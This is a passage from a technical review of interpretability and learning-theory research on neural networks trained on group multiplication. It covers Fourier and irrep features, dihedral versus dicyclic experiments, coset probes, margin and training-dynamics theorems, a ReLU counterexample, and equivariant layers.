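Researchers can also keep the network fixed and change only how they measure it. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* does this for networks trained on modular multiplication. It averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then scores the network by how many neurons share the same strongest frequency. Listing the answers by discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition, while any other order scrambles the pattern. In all 60 networks, the score reached a fixed threshold first in logarithm order. Untrained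 networks already score higher in that order, which gives it an advantage. But when the score in each order had to rise by the same amount above its untrained level, logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each of three primes.

The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's claims that this signal causes and predicts grokking. All 179 networks that generalised had first memorised their training set, so any change during memorisation also comes before generalisation.

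### Two groups with one character table

The matrix and coset accounts both predict logits that correlate with characters, so this correlation can't distinguish between them. Brook's June 2026 LessWrong post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, controls for this by comparing networks trained on two groups with the same character table but different subgroups.

Both groups have 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-gon. If a is the smallest rotation and x is a reflection, then a⁵² = e, xax⁻¹ = a⁻¹ and x² = e. The dicyclic group follows the same rules, except that x² is a²⁶ instead of the identity. It has only one subgroup of order two, while the dihedral group has 53. But the two groups have the same character table, with 4 one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps.

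The two groups' two-dimensional irreps differ in a way that their characters do not show. In the irrep of frequency k, a rotates the plane by k/52 of a full turn, so a²⁶ is the identity matrix if k is even and minus the identity if k is odd. Conjugation by the matrix for x must reverse these rotations. The only real 2 × 2 matrices that do this are multiples of reflections, whose squares are never minus the identity. The dicyclic group, where x² = a²⁶, therefore needs complex numbers for the 13 odd frequencies, and mathematicians call those irreps *quaternionic*. Real matrices suffice for the other 12, and for all 25 in the dihedral group.

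Brook first tested the measuring tools on addition modulo 113. A one-layer transformer reached 99.77% accuracy on unseen pairs, and three frequencies held 94% of the squared size of its embedding. Ablating any one of them raised the loss by at least 9, while ablating any other frequency raised it by at most 0.05. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' findings. Brook had also predicted that the textbook score, which depends only on a + b − c, would explain more than 90% of the variance in the logits, but it explained about 55%. Most of the remainder came from other combinations of the same three frequencies, which shows that a network can use the expected frequencies without closely following the expected formula.

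The first version of the post, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, reported 38 runs per group. Brook later increased this to 138, which changed one of the conclusions:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per group | 38 | 138 |
| Dihedral runs that generalised | 35 | 129 |
| Dicyclic runs that generalised | 29 | 112 |
| Seeds for which both groups generalised | 27 | 105 |
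| Matrix-versus-trace gap, dihedral | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap, dicyclic | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| p-value for the difference in gap | 0.25 | 0.0019 |

The clearest difference is in training, and neither account of the finished network predicts it. In the larger sample, dihedral networks needed about 22,000 passes over the training data on average and dicyclic networks about 40,000. Of the 26 dicyclic failures, 17 never got beyond memorising the training data.

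Brook traced the dicyclic runs for the 105 seeds on which both groups generalised. In 94 of them, the quaternionic irreps formed no earlier than the real ones, typically about 10,500 passes later and close to the point of generalisation. Generalisation probably had to wait for them because the half-turn a²⁶ acts as the identity in every other irrep of the dicyclic group, so those irreps cannot distinguish an element g from a²⁶g. Without a quaternionic irrep, a network can only narrow the product down to two candidates.

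It is less clear why the quaternionic irreps form so slowly, but limited capacity may be the reason. The networks have a width of only 64, and in preliminary runs at four times that width, they learned the dicyclic group about as fast as the dihedral one. Brook had only four such runs per group. *Learning words in groups* (2025) also suggests that capacity matters, since its networks learned every group tested once they were wide enough, and the necessary width depended on the group.

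### What the matrix-versus-trace gap measures

Brook designed the matrix-versus-trace gap to detect a difference in the finished weights. The gap is the share of the variance in the logits that the entries of ρ(abc⁻¹) explain beyond what the trace explains. In the first version the two groups did not differ significantly, and Brook called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". But with four times as many runs the difference was significant, even though the difference between the means had hardly changed (0.019, then 0.025). The dihedral gap was larger, contrary to Brook's prediction.

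The direction is less puzzling if the gap does not measure the use of matrices. In the matrix account, the score is the character of abc⁻¹, which singles out the correct answer without any other matrix entries, so a network that followed that account exactly would have a gap of zero. Brook assumes that any network that generalises must have a positive gap, because a character cannot distinguish conjugate elements. That is true of the character of ab, but the matrix account does not use that character as its score.

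A complete ρ-set circuit, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues proposed, would also produce no gap. Its scores depend on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which equals a⁻¹w⁻¹a if we write w for abc⁻¹. As a runs through the group with w fixed, this expression equals each conjugate of w⁻¹ equally often. The best prediction of the score from w is therefore an average over conjugates, which is a sum of characters, and the other matrix entries do not improve it. A positive gap must therefore arise because the networks depart from these ideal algorithms. The dihedral networks apparently depart from them slightly more, which is not evidence for either account over the other.

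### A probe that has to beat the irreps

To look for cosets, Brook used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations, in this case which coset of a normal subgroup contains ab. The probe often reached 100% accuracy. This is weak evidence for the coset account, because the product determines every coset it belongs to, so any accurate network must carry this information in some form.

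Brook therefore trained a second classifier as a control, giving it only the irreps the network mainly used, usually four or five of the 29. With all 29, the control could reproduce any function on the group, which would make the comparison meaningless. The control reached 100% accuracy wherever the probe did. In the first version, the probe's accuracy was on average 5.5 percentage points lower than the control's for the dihedral group and 4.4 points lower for the dicyclic group. In the larger sample, the probe's accuracy was again no higher than the control's on average.

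The result was less clear in networks without attention, the kind in which Stander and colleagues had found coset circuits. In these networks, the probe beat the control by 1.9 points on the dihedral group, but the confidence interval barely included zero.

This is a better control than the usual one, which only requires a probe to score higher than it does on randomly assigned labels. It shows that a perfect probe score is no evidence for cosets over irreps. Brook's claim that the experiment "rules out a coset advantage" is too strong.

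One reason is that the probes covered only normal subgroups. For a normal subgroup, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. S₅ has only one normal subgroup besides the trivial one and the whole group, the subgroup of even permutations, and only the sign neurons use it in the networks of Stander and colleagues. The other circuits in those networks pair a coset of one subgroup with a coset of a conjugate subgroup, and Brook's probes do not test for that pattern.

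The restriction also removes the advantage of using matched groups. A group's character table determines the number and sizes of its normal subgroups, because each normal subgroup consists of the elements that some set of irreps sends to the identity matrix. The two groups therefore each have seven normal subgroups, with matching sizes. They differ in their non-normal subgroups, such as the 52 that each contain one reflection and the identity, but the probes never tested any non-normal subgroups.

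Brook also presents the irrep and coset accounts as incompatible and does not mention Wu and colleagues, who had combined them in 2024. In the combined account, a neuron's weights use a single irrep and are also constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Coset information therefore lies inside the irreps the network uses, so a probe should not beat a control built from those irreps, which is what Brook found. The control could only have revealed coset information stored outside those irreps.

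McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, looked instead at the inputs to individual neurons and reported that these inputs concentrate on cosets and approximate cosets. Both findings can be true, since neurons can respond to cosets while using only a few irreps.

The dicyclic group does allow a sharper test. As an earlier section showed, a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can use only irreps in which that subgroup fixes some nonzero vector. Every nontrivial subgroup of this dicyclic group contains either the half-turn or the 13 rotations that are powers of a⁴. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps (all except frequency 13), the half-turn reverses every vector and a⁴ rotates every vector, so neither fixes any nonzero vector. Weights confined to one of these 12 irreps therefore cannot be constant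 on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. Every accurate dicyclic network needs at least one quaternionic irrep, and if it relies on any of these 12, exact cosets cannot be the whole explanation, although approximate cosets still could be. Brook reports only the combined energy of the quaternionic irreps, but measuring each one separately would show whether networks rely on any of the 12.

This single post covers one pair of groups, and Brook describes it as a first interpretability project and asks for feedback on the method. It is still useful because the difference in training speed appeared in two architectures. The first version mistakenly treated all 25 two-dimensional irreps of the dicyclic group as quaternionic, which Brook later corrected. The interpretation of the weights is much less certain than the measurements.

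### Commutativity, identity and subgroups

Kvinge and colleagues asked a broader question in January 2026. Does a network trained only to predict products also encode notions that a mathematician would use to describe the group? They are interested in whether trained networks could reveal unfamiliar mathematics, and they began with notions whose right answers are known. They trained transformers and ordinary multilayer networks on cyclic groups with 64 to 512 elements, on S₄, S₅ and S₆, and on the symmetries of polygons with 30 to 240 sides. Their tests and results were as follows:

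| Notion | Test | Evidence found? |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Do predictions for ab and ba agree more often than for other pairs with equal products? | Yes |
| Commutativity | Do they still agree when a never appeared in training? | Yes, but weak |
| Commutativity | Are the activations for ab and ba unusually similar? | Yes |
| Identity | Does accuracy on products with e improve separately from overall accuracy? | No |
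| Identity | Can the network multiply e by an element it never saw in training? | No |
| Subgroups | Does accuracy within a subgroup improve separately? | No |
| Subgroups | Can a probe tell whether both operands belong to a subgroup? | Yes, in some networks |

The evidence for commutativity comes only from cyclic groups. On addition modulo 100, predictions for ab and ba came to agree earlier in training than predictions for other pairs with the same sum. For elements withheld from training, agreement stayed above the 1% that independent random guesses would produce, but a network that favours a few answers for unfamiliar inputs would also exceed 1%. Transformers also turn an element into the same vector in either position, apart from a position marker, so ab and ba start out similar. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. A good control would be to run the same tests on a non-abelian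 group, where ab and ba often differ. If the network still treated them alike, the architecture would be responsible.

A network's failure to multiply e by an unseen element is weak evidence about whether it has a notion of the identity. If two elements never appear as operands during training, exchanging their input symbols would leave the training data unchanged, so the network cannot learn from the data which symbol belongs to which element. A person who understood identities would also have to guess, given only these arbitrary symbols. The other identity test, which used products with e from the ordinary test set, is fairer. The networks learned these products no sooner than others.

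Kvinge and colleagues compared each subgroup probe with one trained on a random set containing the same number of elements. The probes usually did much better on real subgroups, especially in later layers. This rules out that a probe can learn any grouping of the elements equally well, but not Brook's simpler explanation. The subgroups were the even permutations in S₅, the rotations of two polygons, and two subgroups of addition modulo 100, all of them normal. The sign irrep, which all four of Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ transformers used, already separates even permutations from odd ones, but it does not separate a random set of 60 permutations from the rest. The probe's success on even permutations may therefore show only that the network uses the sign irrep, and a control built from the network's irreps could check this.

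The probe results also varied from run to run. Probes found no trace of the even permutations in transformers that learned S₅ within 20 to 50 passes over the data, but they did in those that took more than 100 passes. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training leads to cleaner solutions with more algebraic structure. Some networks predicted products accurately even though the probes did little better than guessing, so accuracy does not require linearly readable information about a subgroup, at least in the layers they probed.

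Knowing the group makes a probe much easier to interpret, because the labels are certain and researchers can work out which other features would give the same score. But a probe only shows that information can be read from the activations, and the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires removing the information and checking whether the network's answers change, which Kvinge and colleagues did not attempt.

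Brook considered such a test but found that the networks were too small for it. The functions on a group of 104 elements form a 104-dimensional space. Those that are constant on the cosets of one of the seven normal subgroups span 56 of these dimensions. The test would delete the other 48 and check whether the network could still multiply. But the directions that separate the cosets can take up as many as 89 dimensions, and the network has only 64, so nothing could be deleted without also damaging the coset information. In a network four times as wide, these directions take up 96 of 256 dimensions, which leaves enough room for the experiment.

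## Theory of training: why neurons settle on single representations

Probes and ablations describe the trained network, but they don't explain why training produces neurons that each use a single frequency or irrep. Almost every possible weight vector for a neuron mixes all the irreps. Since 2023, researchers have proved several results about why the mixtures disappear, mostly for networks simpler than the ones others have reverse-engineered.

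Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, studied which networks have the largest margin when the overall size of the weights is fixed, rather than the path that training takes. A network's margin is the smallest amount, over all input pairs, by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. They fixed the size of the weights because larger weights give larger margins. For addition modulo a prime p, each neuron in a maximum-margin network has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, all cosines of the same frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. They proved a similar result for finite groups whose irreps are all real, under a further condition on the characters, with each neuron's weights lying in a single irrep.

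The neurons in these theorems square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The theorem for modular addition requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. The theorems measure the size of the network's weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. They use cubes because doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, so the cube of the length shows how much the neuron can contribute. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squares, which would favour a few large neurons over many small ones, whereas the sum of the cubes is the same however the total contribution is divided among neurons.

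A bigger gap is that training may never reach the largest margin. To close it, somebody had to follow the weights as they change.

### Why one frequency beats several

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in networks with one hidden layer. When the weights are small, all the logits are close to zero, so every answer gets about the same probability. Lowering the cross-entropy loss then amounts to raising the *average margin*, the correct logit minus the mean of all the logits. The average margin is a sum of one contribution from each neuron, so the neurons train independently.

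For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution splits further into one term per frequency. Let αₖ and α′ₖ be the amplitudes of frequency k in the neuron's two lists of input weights, and βₖ its amplitude in the output weights. The phases are φₖ, φ′ₖ and ψₖ. The term for frequency k is then proportional to

αₖ α′ₖ βₖ cos(φₖ + φ′ₖ − ψₖ).

The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the input phases. The product of amplitudes explains why one frequency is better than several. Suppose the squared amplitudes in each list must sum to 1. A neuron that puts all its weight into one frequency scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A neuron that splits its weight evenly between two frequencies has amplitudes of 1/√2 and scores 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. With an even split across ten frequencies, the score is about 0.32. Spreading the weight always lowers the score because the score is cubic in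 the amplitudes, while the constraint is quadratic.

### How the waves add up to the right answer

A single neuron of this kind gives a poor answer. For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/p as before, and suppose that both operands have the same phase φ and that the output phase is 2φ. The neuron's squared input is

[cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ)]² = 1 + cos(w(x − y)) + ½cos(2wx + 2φ) + ½cos(2wy + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y) + 2φ).

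To get the neuron's contribution to the logit of z, we multiply this by cos(wz + 2φ). Now suppose that the network has many neurons of this frequency, with phases spread evenly around the circle, so that we can average over φ. The first two terms do not contain φ, and their products with cos(wz + 2φ) average to zero. For the other three, the rule cos A cos B = ½cos(A − B) + ½cos(A + B) applies. The phase cancels in A − B and becomes 4φ in A + B, so only the first half survives the averaging:

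½cos(w(x + y − z)) + ¼cos(w(2x − z)) + ¼cos(w(2y − z)).

The first term peaks at the right answer. The other two peak at 2x and 2y, which are wrong unless x = y. If the output phase were 2φ + c instead, all three peaks would shift, and the first would no longer be at the right answer.

Adding all (p − 1)/2 frequencies sharpens the peaks, because the cosines sum to (p − 1)/2 at a peak and to −½ everywhere else. If x and y differ, the right answer scores p/4 − ½, the two false peaks score p/8 − ½, and every other candidate scores −½. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25, while 6 and 5 (twice 3 and twice 6) score 0.375 and the rest score −0.5. He and colleagues call the result a flawed indicator function. The false peaks do no harm once the weights are large enough for the softmax to pick out the highest score.

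The false peaks are the weakness of the pizza algorithm in another form. For a single frequency, the three terms combine into cos²(w(x − y)/2) · cos(w(x + y − z)), which is the pizza score with its first factor squared. When the modulus is even, the false peaks can merge and tie with the right answer. Modulo 12, for example, 1 and 7 both double to 2, so 2 scores as high as the right answer, 8. If the operands have separate input weights with independent phases, as in the network whose neurons traced out a torus, the false peaks average to zero too.

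The trained networks fit this description well. When He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for addition modulo 23, each neuron ended up with one frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, the phases were evenly spread, and each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase. They then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³.

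Evenly spread phases explain the difference. Shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of a neuron's input but leaves cos(wz + 2φ) unchanged. When two neurons are half a turn apart, the odd parts of their activations therefore cancel and only the even parts contribute. The even part of the ReLU is |x|/2, while x and x³ are odd functions, so their contributions cancel completely.

He and colleagues also built networks by hand from 128 such neurons to test whether the variety of frequencies and phases matters. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

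### How the starting weights decide the frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. While the weights are small, each frequency evolves on its own. With shared input weights, the misalignment of a frequency is D = 2φ − ψ, and the amplitudes and the misalignment follow

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D.

If α and β start out equal, the bracket in the last line stays positive, and D shrinks to zero from either side unless it starts at exactly half a turn, where it stays. This produces the fixed relation between the phases of a simple neuron. The relation forms early. By the time sin D has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, the output amplitude has grown less than fourfold.

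A frequency whose phases start more than a quarter turn out of alignment shrinks at first, because cos D is negative, and this delays its growth. Once the phases agree, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so a small lead widens. If two aligned frequencies start with amplitudes of 1 and 0.9, the second has reached only about 8 when the first reaches 100.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved it in two simplified cases. If all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. If all phases start out aligned, the frequency with the largest amplitude wins. With ordinary random weights, both amplitude and misalignment vary, and in experiments the winner typically starts with a large amplitude and a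 small misalignment. This dependence on the starting weights is at least part of why networks trained from different seeds end up with different frequencies or irreps.

If each neuron settles on a frequency independently, the neurons in a wide network should together cover every frequency. This matches the one-hot networks of McCracken and colleagues, which learned all of them. But independence does not explain why networks with a trainable embedding, including the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, learn only a handful.

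### The theorem for every finite group

In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the result from modular addition to every finite group. They proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The neuron's Fourier coefficient matrices at that irrep become rank one and align across the layers, so that each is proportional to a product of the other two.

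For a real irrep, this means that a neuron has three vectors p, q and r and, up to scale, the following weights:

- input from the left operand: qᵀρ(x)p
- input from the right operand: pᵀρ(y)r
- output to candidate z: qᵀρ(z)r

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of their S₅ networks. Setting p = a, q = b and r = −b′ turns one set of formulas into the other.

The earlier arithmetic explains both the rank and the choice of irrep. The quantity that training increases, which He and colleagues call the energy, is now a sum over irreps of d times the trace of a product of three coefficient matrices. This trace is at most the sum of the products of the matrices' singular values, so dividing the weights among several singular directions lowers the energy as much as dividing them among several frequencies.

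That shows only where the energy is highest, and training could still get stuck lower down. Most of the proof deals with this possibility. He and colleagues classify every point at which the weights would stop changing. Some can attract only neurons whose starting weights satisfy exact equalities, which happens with probability zero. Others, including neurons that combine two irreps, are saddle points, where some small change would raise the energy. They prove that a random start almost never leads to a saddle, which leaves only the single-irrep, rank-one solutions.

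A short calculation shows what many such neurons compute together. Suppose that p, q and r are independent and point in every direction equally often. Squaring the neuron's input gives two squared terms and a cross term. After multiplication by the output weight, one squared term contains r only once and the other contains q only once, so both average to zero. The cross term is

2 · qᵀρ(x)p · pᵀρ(y)r · qᵀρ(z)r.

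Averaging over p turns the first two factors into qᵀρ(xy)r/d. Averaging over q and r then leaves (2/d³) · tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)), a multiple of the character of xyz⁻¹. This is the score Chughtai and colleagues describe. The layer as a whole therefore multiplies two matrices, although no single neuron does.

However, the theory does not explain why coset neurons form. The energy does not depend on the directions of p, q and r, and the starting weights favour no direction. A typical neuron in an irrep of dimension two or more would therefore use only that irrep, but would not be constant on the cosets of any subgroup. Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of the neurons in their ReLU networks are nearly constant on cosets. Something the theorem leaves out must be responsible, perhaps the ReLU itself or weight decay.

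The theorem applies to a simplified setting in which the neurons square their inputs and training uses the complete multiplication table. The overall scale of the output stays fixed at a small value while the weights change direction, which keeps the logits near zero. The theorem also concerns an approximation to the loss that is accurate only for small logits. He et al. prove that the real and approximate training paths stay close over any fixed period if the scale is small enough, but their bound on the gap grows exponentially with time, and convergence is reached only in the limit of infinite time.

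In a second stage, they freeze the directions and let the scale grow. The results for the two stages do not all cover the same groups:

| What He and colleagues proved | Which groups |
|---|---|
| Each neuron converges to one irrep, with aligned rank-one coefficients | All finite groups |
| If the right answer already has the highest score, growing the scale drives the loss to zero | All finite groups |
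| The right answer does have the highest score in a wide enough network | Abelian groups of odd size |
| All non-trivial irreps are equally likely, and the phases are uniform | Abelian groups of odd size |
| Alignment and selection happen exponentially fast, from specially chosen starting weights | Abelian groups of odd size |

The restriction to odd sizes excludes irreps that are their own complex conjugates, and the tie modulo 12 shows that this restriction matters. The abelian results also assume shared input weights. For non-abelian groups, the evidence is experimental. He and colleagues trained a network on a group of 21 elements with irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. The network reached perfect accuracy, and its neurons settled on single irreps with coefficients close to rank one.

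### A neuron that never finds a frequency

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed in August that ReLU neurons do not always settle on a single representation, although researchers have often seen them do so. The question came from a collection of open problems that Lionel Levine, who wrote *Math for AI safety*, had released to draw mathematicians into the field. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of these problems.

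The network has one ReLU neuron and is trained without weight decay on the complete addition table modulo a prime p of at least 5. One neuron cannot learn to add, but its weights might still settle on a single frequency. The problem was to prove or refute that they almost surely do if the neuron is initially active on at least one input pair.

In Memana's first construction, the neuron is active only on the pair (0, 0), and its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than for the other answers, so it makes the correct answer less likely whenever it is active. Training therefore lowers the neuron's input, which reaches zero after a finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, so the gradient is zero and the weights never change again. Apart from its mean, each list of weights is a single spike at 0, which contains all frequencies equally. Each frequency accounts for 2/(p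 − 1) of the squared size of the weights, or 1.8% for p = 113.

In a second construction, which Memana developed with GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active. It again starts active on one pair, but now its output weights favour the right answer. Training makes the weights grow without limit, and the loss on that pair goes to zero. The loss on all other pairs remains at log p, the loss from guessing. The neuron has memorised one entry of the table, and its spectrum is just as flat. Both constructions survive small changes to the starting weights, so both have positive probability when those weights are random.

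These results don't contradict the June theorem, because a squaring neuron has no inactive region. Its output changes with its input everywhere except at exactly zero, whereas both of Memana's constructions rely on a range of inputs for which the neuron outputs exactly zero. Network size matters less than it might seem. In the approximation that He and colleagues use, neurons do not affect one another, so their theorem would hold for a network with a single squaring neuron, although Morwani and colleagues need 4(p − 1) neurons. The question is still open for softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is positive everywhere.

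The constructions also don't show that such failures are common. A random neuron is active on about half of all pairs. For it to be active on exactly one pair, p − 1 other pairs with no operands in common must all give negative sums, each with probability ½. Modulo 113, fewer than one neuron in 10²⁹ starts out this way. Neurons may also die in more ordinary ways, and two of the 128 neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network were never active. But a trained network of that size is unlikely to contain Memana's neurons by chance.

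The counterexample rules out a general theorem that every active ReLU neuron must end up with one frequency. He and colleagues show something much narrower: if a ReLU neuron already has a single frequency and aligned phases, the gradient keeps those phases fixed while pushing a little weight into multiples of the frequency. The push towards the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r².

### Deriving the Fourier basis from the data

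He and colleagues write the weights in terms of irreps from the start in both papers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this assumes the answer for modular addition. In October, they derived the basis from statistics of the training data.

When the weights are small, the gradient for the symbol x depends mainly on one probability table, which records how often each second operand y occurs with each answer z, given x. If the data contain the complete addition table, z is always y + x, so the probability table is a shift by x places, up to a constant factor. The eigenvectors of a one-place shift are the complex waves e^(2πiks/p), where s is the position, and all shifts share these eigenvectors because shifts commute. The Fourier modes are therefore already in the data, and each non-zero frequency evolves separately because no shift mixes it with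 another.

On a non-abelian group, the shifts become multiplications by x, which do not commute and have no complete set of shared eigenvectors. One can at most split them all into the same smallest blocks, which are the irreps. Wang and colleagues do not cover the non-abelian case, since their second example, XOR, is also an abelian group.

Their equations include weight decay, which acts as a threshold. A mode's growth is roughly proportional to the square of its amplitude, while its decay is proportional to the amplitude itself, so modes that start too small or too badly aligned die out. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had most of their weight in one frequency.

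The same threshold separates rule from noise. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random numbers:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Almost all correct |
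| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

In theory, random labels weaken the average push towards Fourier modes only in proportion to their number, here by a tenth. The experiments were consistent with this: the neurons with the cleanest frequencies grew almost entirely because of the correctly labelled pairs.

### Training on part of the table

The theorems by He and colleagues assume training on the complete table, so they explain how Fourier features form but not why a network that has memorised its examples later forms them. The June paper lists grokking as an open problem.

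The February paper does describe grokking, using experiments instead of proofs. He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with strong weight decay, and distinguished three stages. In the first, the network memorises the training pairs. It first learns the pairs that appear in both orders, and its accuracy on the others drops to zero before it learns them too. By the end of this stage, test accuracy is about 70%, but only because the network adds the two embeddings and so gives (y, x) the same answer as (x, y). It fails on every pair it has seen in neither order. Each neuron already has a dominant frequency by then, with a lot of noise in the other frequencies.

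In the second stage, the loss still pushes the weights to grow while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies, and test loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay acts almost alone. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly rises to 100%.

Nanda and colleagues described a similar sequence, but in their transformer the test loss fell while the weights were shrinking. Here most of the fall comes while the weights are still growing, so a shrinking weight norm is not a reliable sign that a network has started to generalise, even on the same task.

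Tian (2025), in *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization*, gives a more theoretical account, also in three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Then the hidden neurons learn independently, each climbing an energy function whose peaks are the useful features. Finally, the neurons begin to affect one another. The energy function depends on the training data, so Tian also calculates how many examples keep the right peaks in place. For a group with M elements, a random sample of the order of M log M of the M² pairs in the table is enough, a share that shrinks as the group grows.

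For S₅, M log M is about 575 pairs, or 4% of the table, while the transformer of Power and colleagues needed about a quarter of it. The figures don't conflict because the bound leaves out a constant factor, but this also means we can't use it to predict the threshold for a particular network. The bound guarantees that the peaks exist, but not that training will reach them.

### Which irreps does training select?

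*Math for AI safety* turns the remaining question into an open problem. Take a finite group and a network with one hidden layer, start from random Gaussian weights, and train with weight decay. Which irreps will the network learn, and with what probability, as the width and the strength of the decay vary? Levine regards this kind of selection as a safety matter because two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if training has found different algorithms. (For networks that receive encoded sequences instead of one-hot pairs, Marchetti and colleagues study the order in which the irreps appear.)

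For squaring neurons on an abelian group of odd size, a given neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep. On non-abelian groups, some irreps are more likely than others, and the energy is a poor predictor of which. A neuron can reach a higher energy in a low-dimensional irrep, since the maximum for a real irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d. Yet when He and colleagues trained wide networks on S₄, more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional irreps. They explain that training can stop at any rank-one solution, so the outcome depends on the starting weights. Random weights favor the larger irreps because an irrep's average initial share is proportional to d².

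The six-dimensional irrep never appeared in the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅ with ReLUs and weight decay. If the head start alone determined which irrep a neuron uses, many neurons would have used that one.

The circuit sizes Wu and colleagues calculated suggest how to reconcile these findings. Those networks were too small for a complete ρ-set circuit of that irrep, so many neurons may start towards it and then fade because they are still too few to form a working circuit. The theorem can't be used to test this idea because it assumes that neurons never affect one another and leaves out weight decay. Levine's problem is about both network width and weight decay.

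## Theory and measurement: invariant and equivariant networks

So far, the networks' inputs have been group elements. In many practical tasks, the group instead acts on the inputs, for example by rotating a photograph or reordering the points of a 3D scan. A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. *Invariance* is the special case in which the output doesn't change, as when a network only has to name the object in a photograph.

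If a network's designers build a symmetry into it, representation theory determines which weights it can have. If the network has to learn the symmetry from examples, these exact results may not apply, and researchers need to measure how much of the symmetry it learned.

### Schur's lemma

A linear map T from an irrep ρ to an irrep σ is equivariant if Tρ(g) = σ(g)T for every group element g. If T sends a vector v to zero, it also sends ρ(g)v to zero, because Tρ(g)v = σ(g)Tv = 0. The group therefore preserves the set of vectors that T sends to zero. The only subspaces of an irrep that the group preserves are zero and the whole space, so T sends either every vector to zero or only the zero vector. By the same reasoning, the outputs of T are either just zero or the whole second space. T is therefore either zero or invertible, and it can be invertible only if the two irreps are the same up to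 a change of basis (Schur's lemma).

Over the complex numbers, an equivariant map from an irrep to itself is multiplication by a single number. Such a map T has an eigenvalue λ, and T − λI is equivariant but not invertible, so it is zero. Over the real numbers, a layer can rotate a frequency's plane as well as rescale it, because rotations of the plane commute with one another.

A layer usually contains many irreps, some of them several times. An equivariant linear layer can mix copies of the same irrep, but not irreps of different types.

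For a first example, put n numbers around a ring and take a linear layer that commutes with every shift. Let the list c be the layer's response to a single 1 at position 0. A 1 at position x must then produce the same response shifted by x places, so for any input f the output at position y is

Σ c(y − x) f(x), summing over x, with y − x taken modulo n.

This is a convolution, the operation that convolutional image networks use. It has n free parameters, while an unrestricted layer has n². Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024), in *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*, make the same count for square images whose opposite edges are joined. For a ten-by-ten image, a convolution has 100 free parameters and an unrestricted map has 10,000. In the Fourier basis, the n complex frequencies are all different irreps, so by Schur's lemma the layer can only multiply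 each one by a number. For example, averaging each position's two neighbours multiplies frequency k by cos(2πk/n).

Now let the n numbers belong to n points in arbitrary order, and let the layer T commute with every permutation. Relabelling the points can move any diagonal entry of T to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position. The diagonal entries must therefore all be equal, and so must the off-diagonal entries. This gives T = aI + bJ, where J is the all-ones matrix, so each point's output is a times its own value plus b times the total. T has two free parameters for any n. Machine-learning researchers call networks of this kind *deep sets*.

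T depends on two numbers, a and b, because the permutation matrices contain two irreps. It multiplies the trivial irrep by a + nb and the standard irrep by a.

### What a ReLU does to the irreps

With linear layers alone, different irreps would never interact. A ReLU makes them interact, but it also limits how the group can act on a layer. It applies the same function to every coordinate, so it commutes with any group that only permutes the coordinates. It does not commute with a change of sign, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1. Gibson and colleagues prove that if a finite group acts on a layer and commutes with a ReLU in some basis, the layer is equivalent to one whose coordinates the group permutes. The same holds for any nonlinear piecewise linear activation that isn't an odd function.

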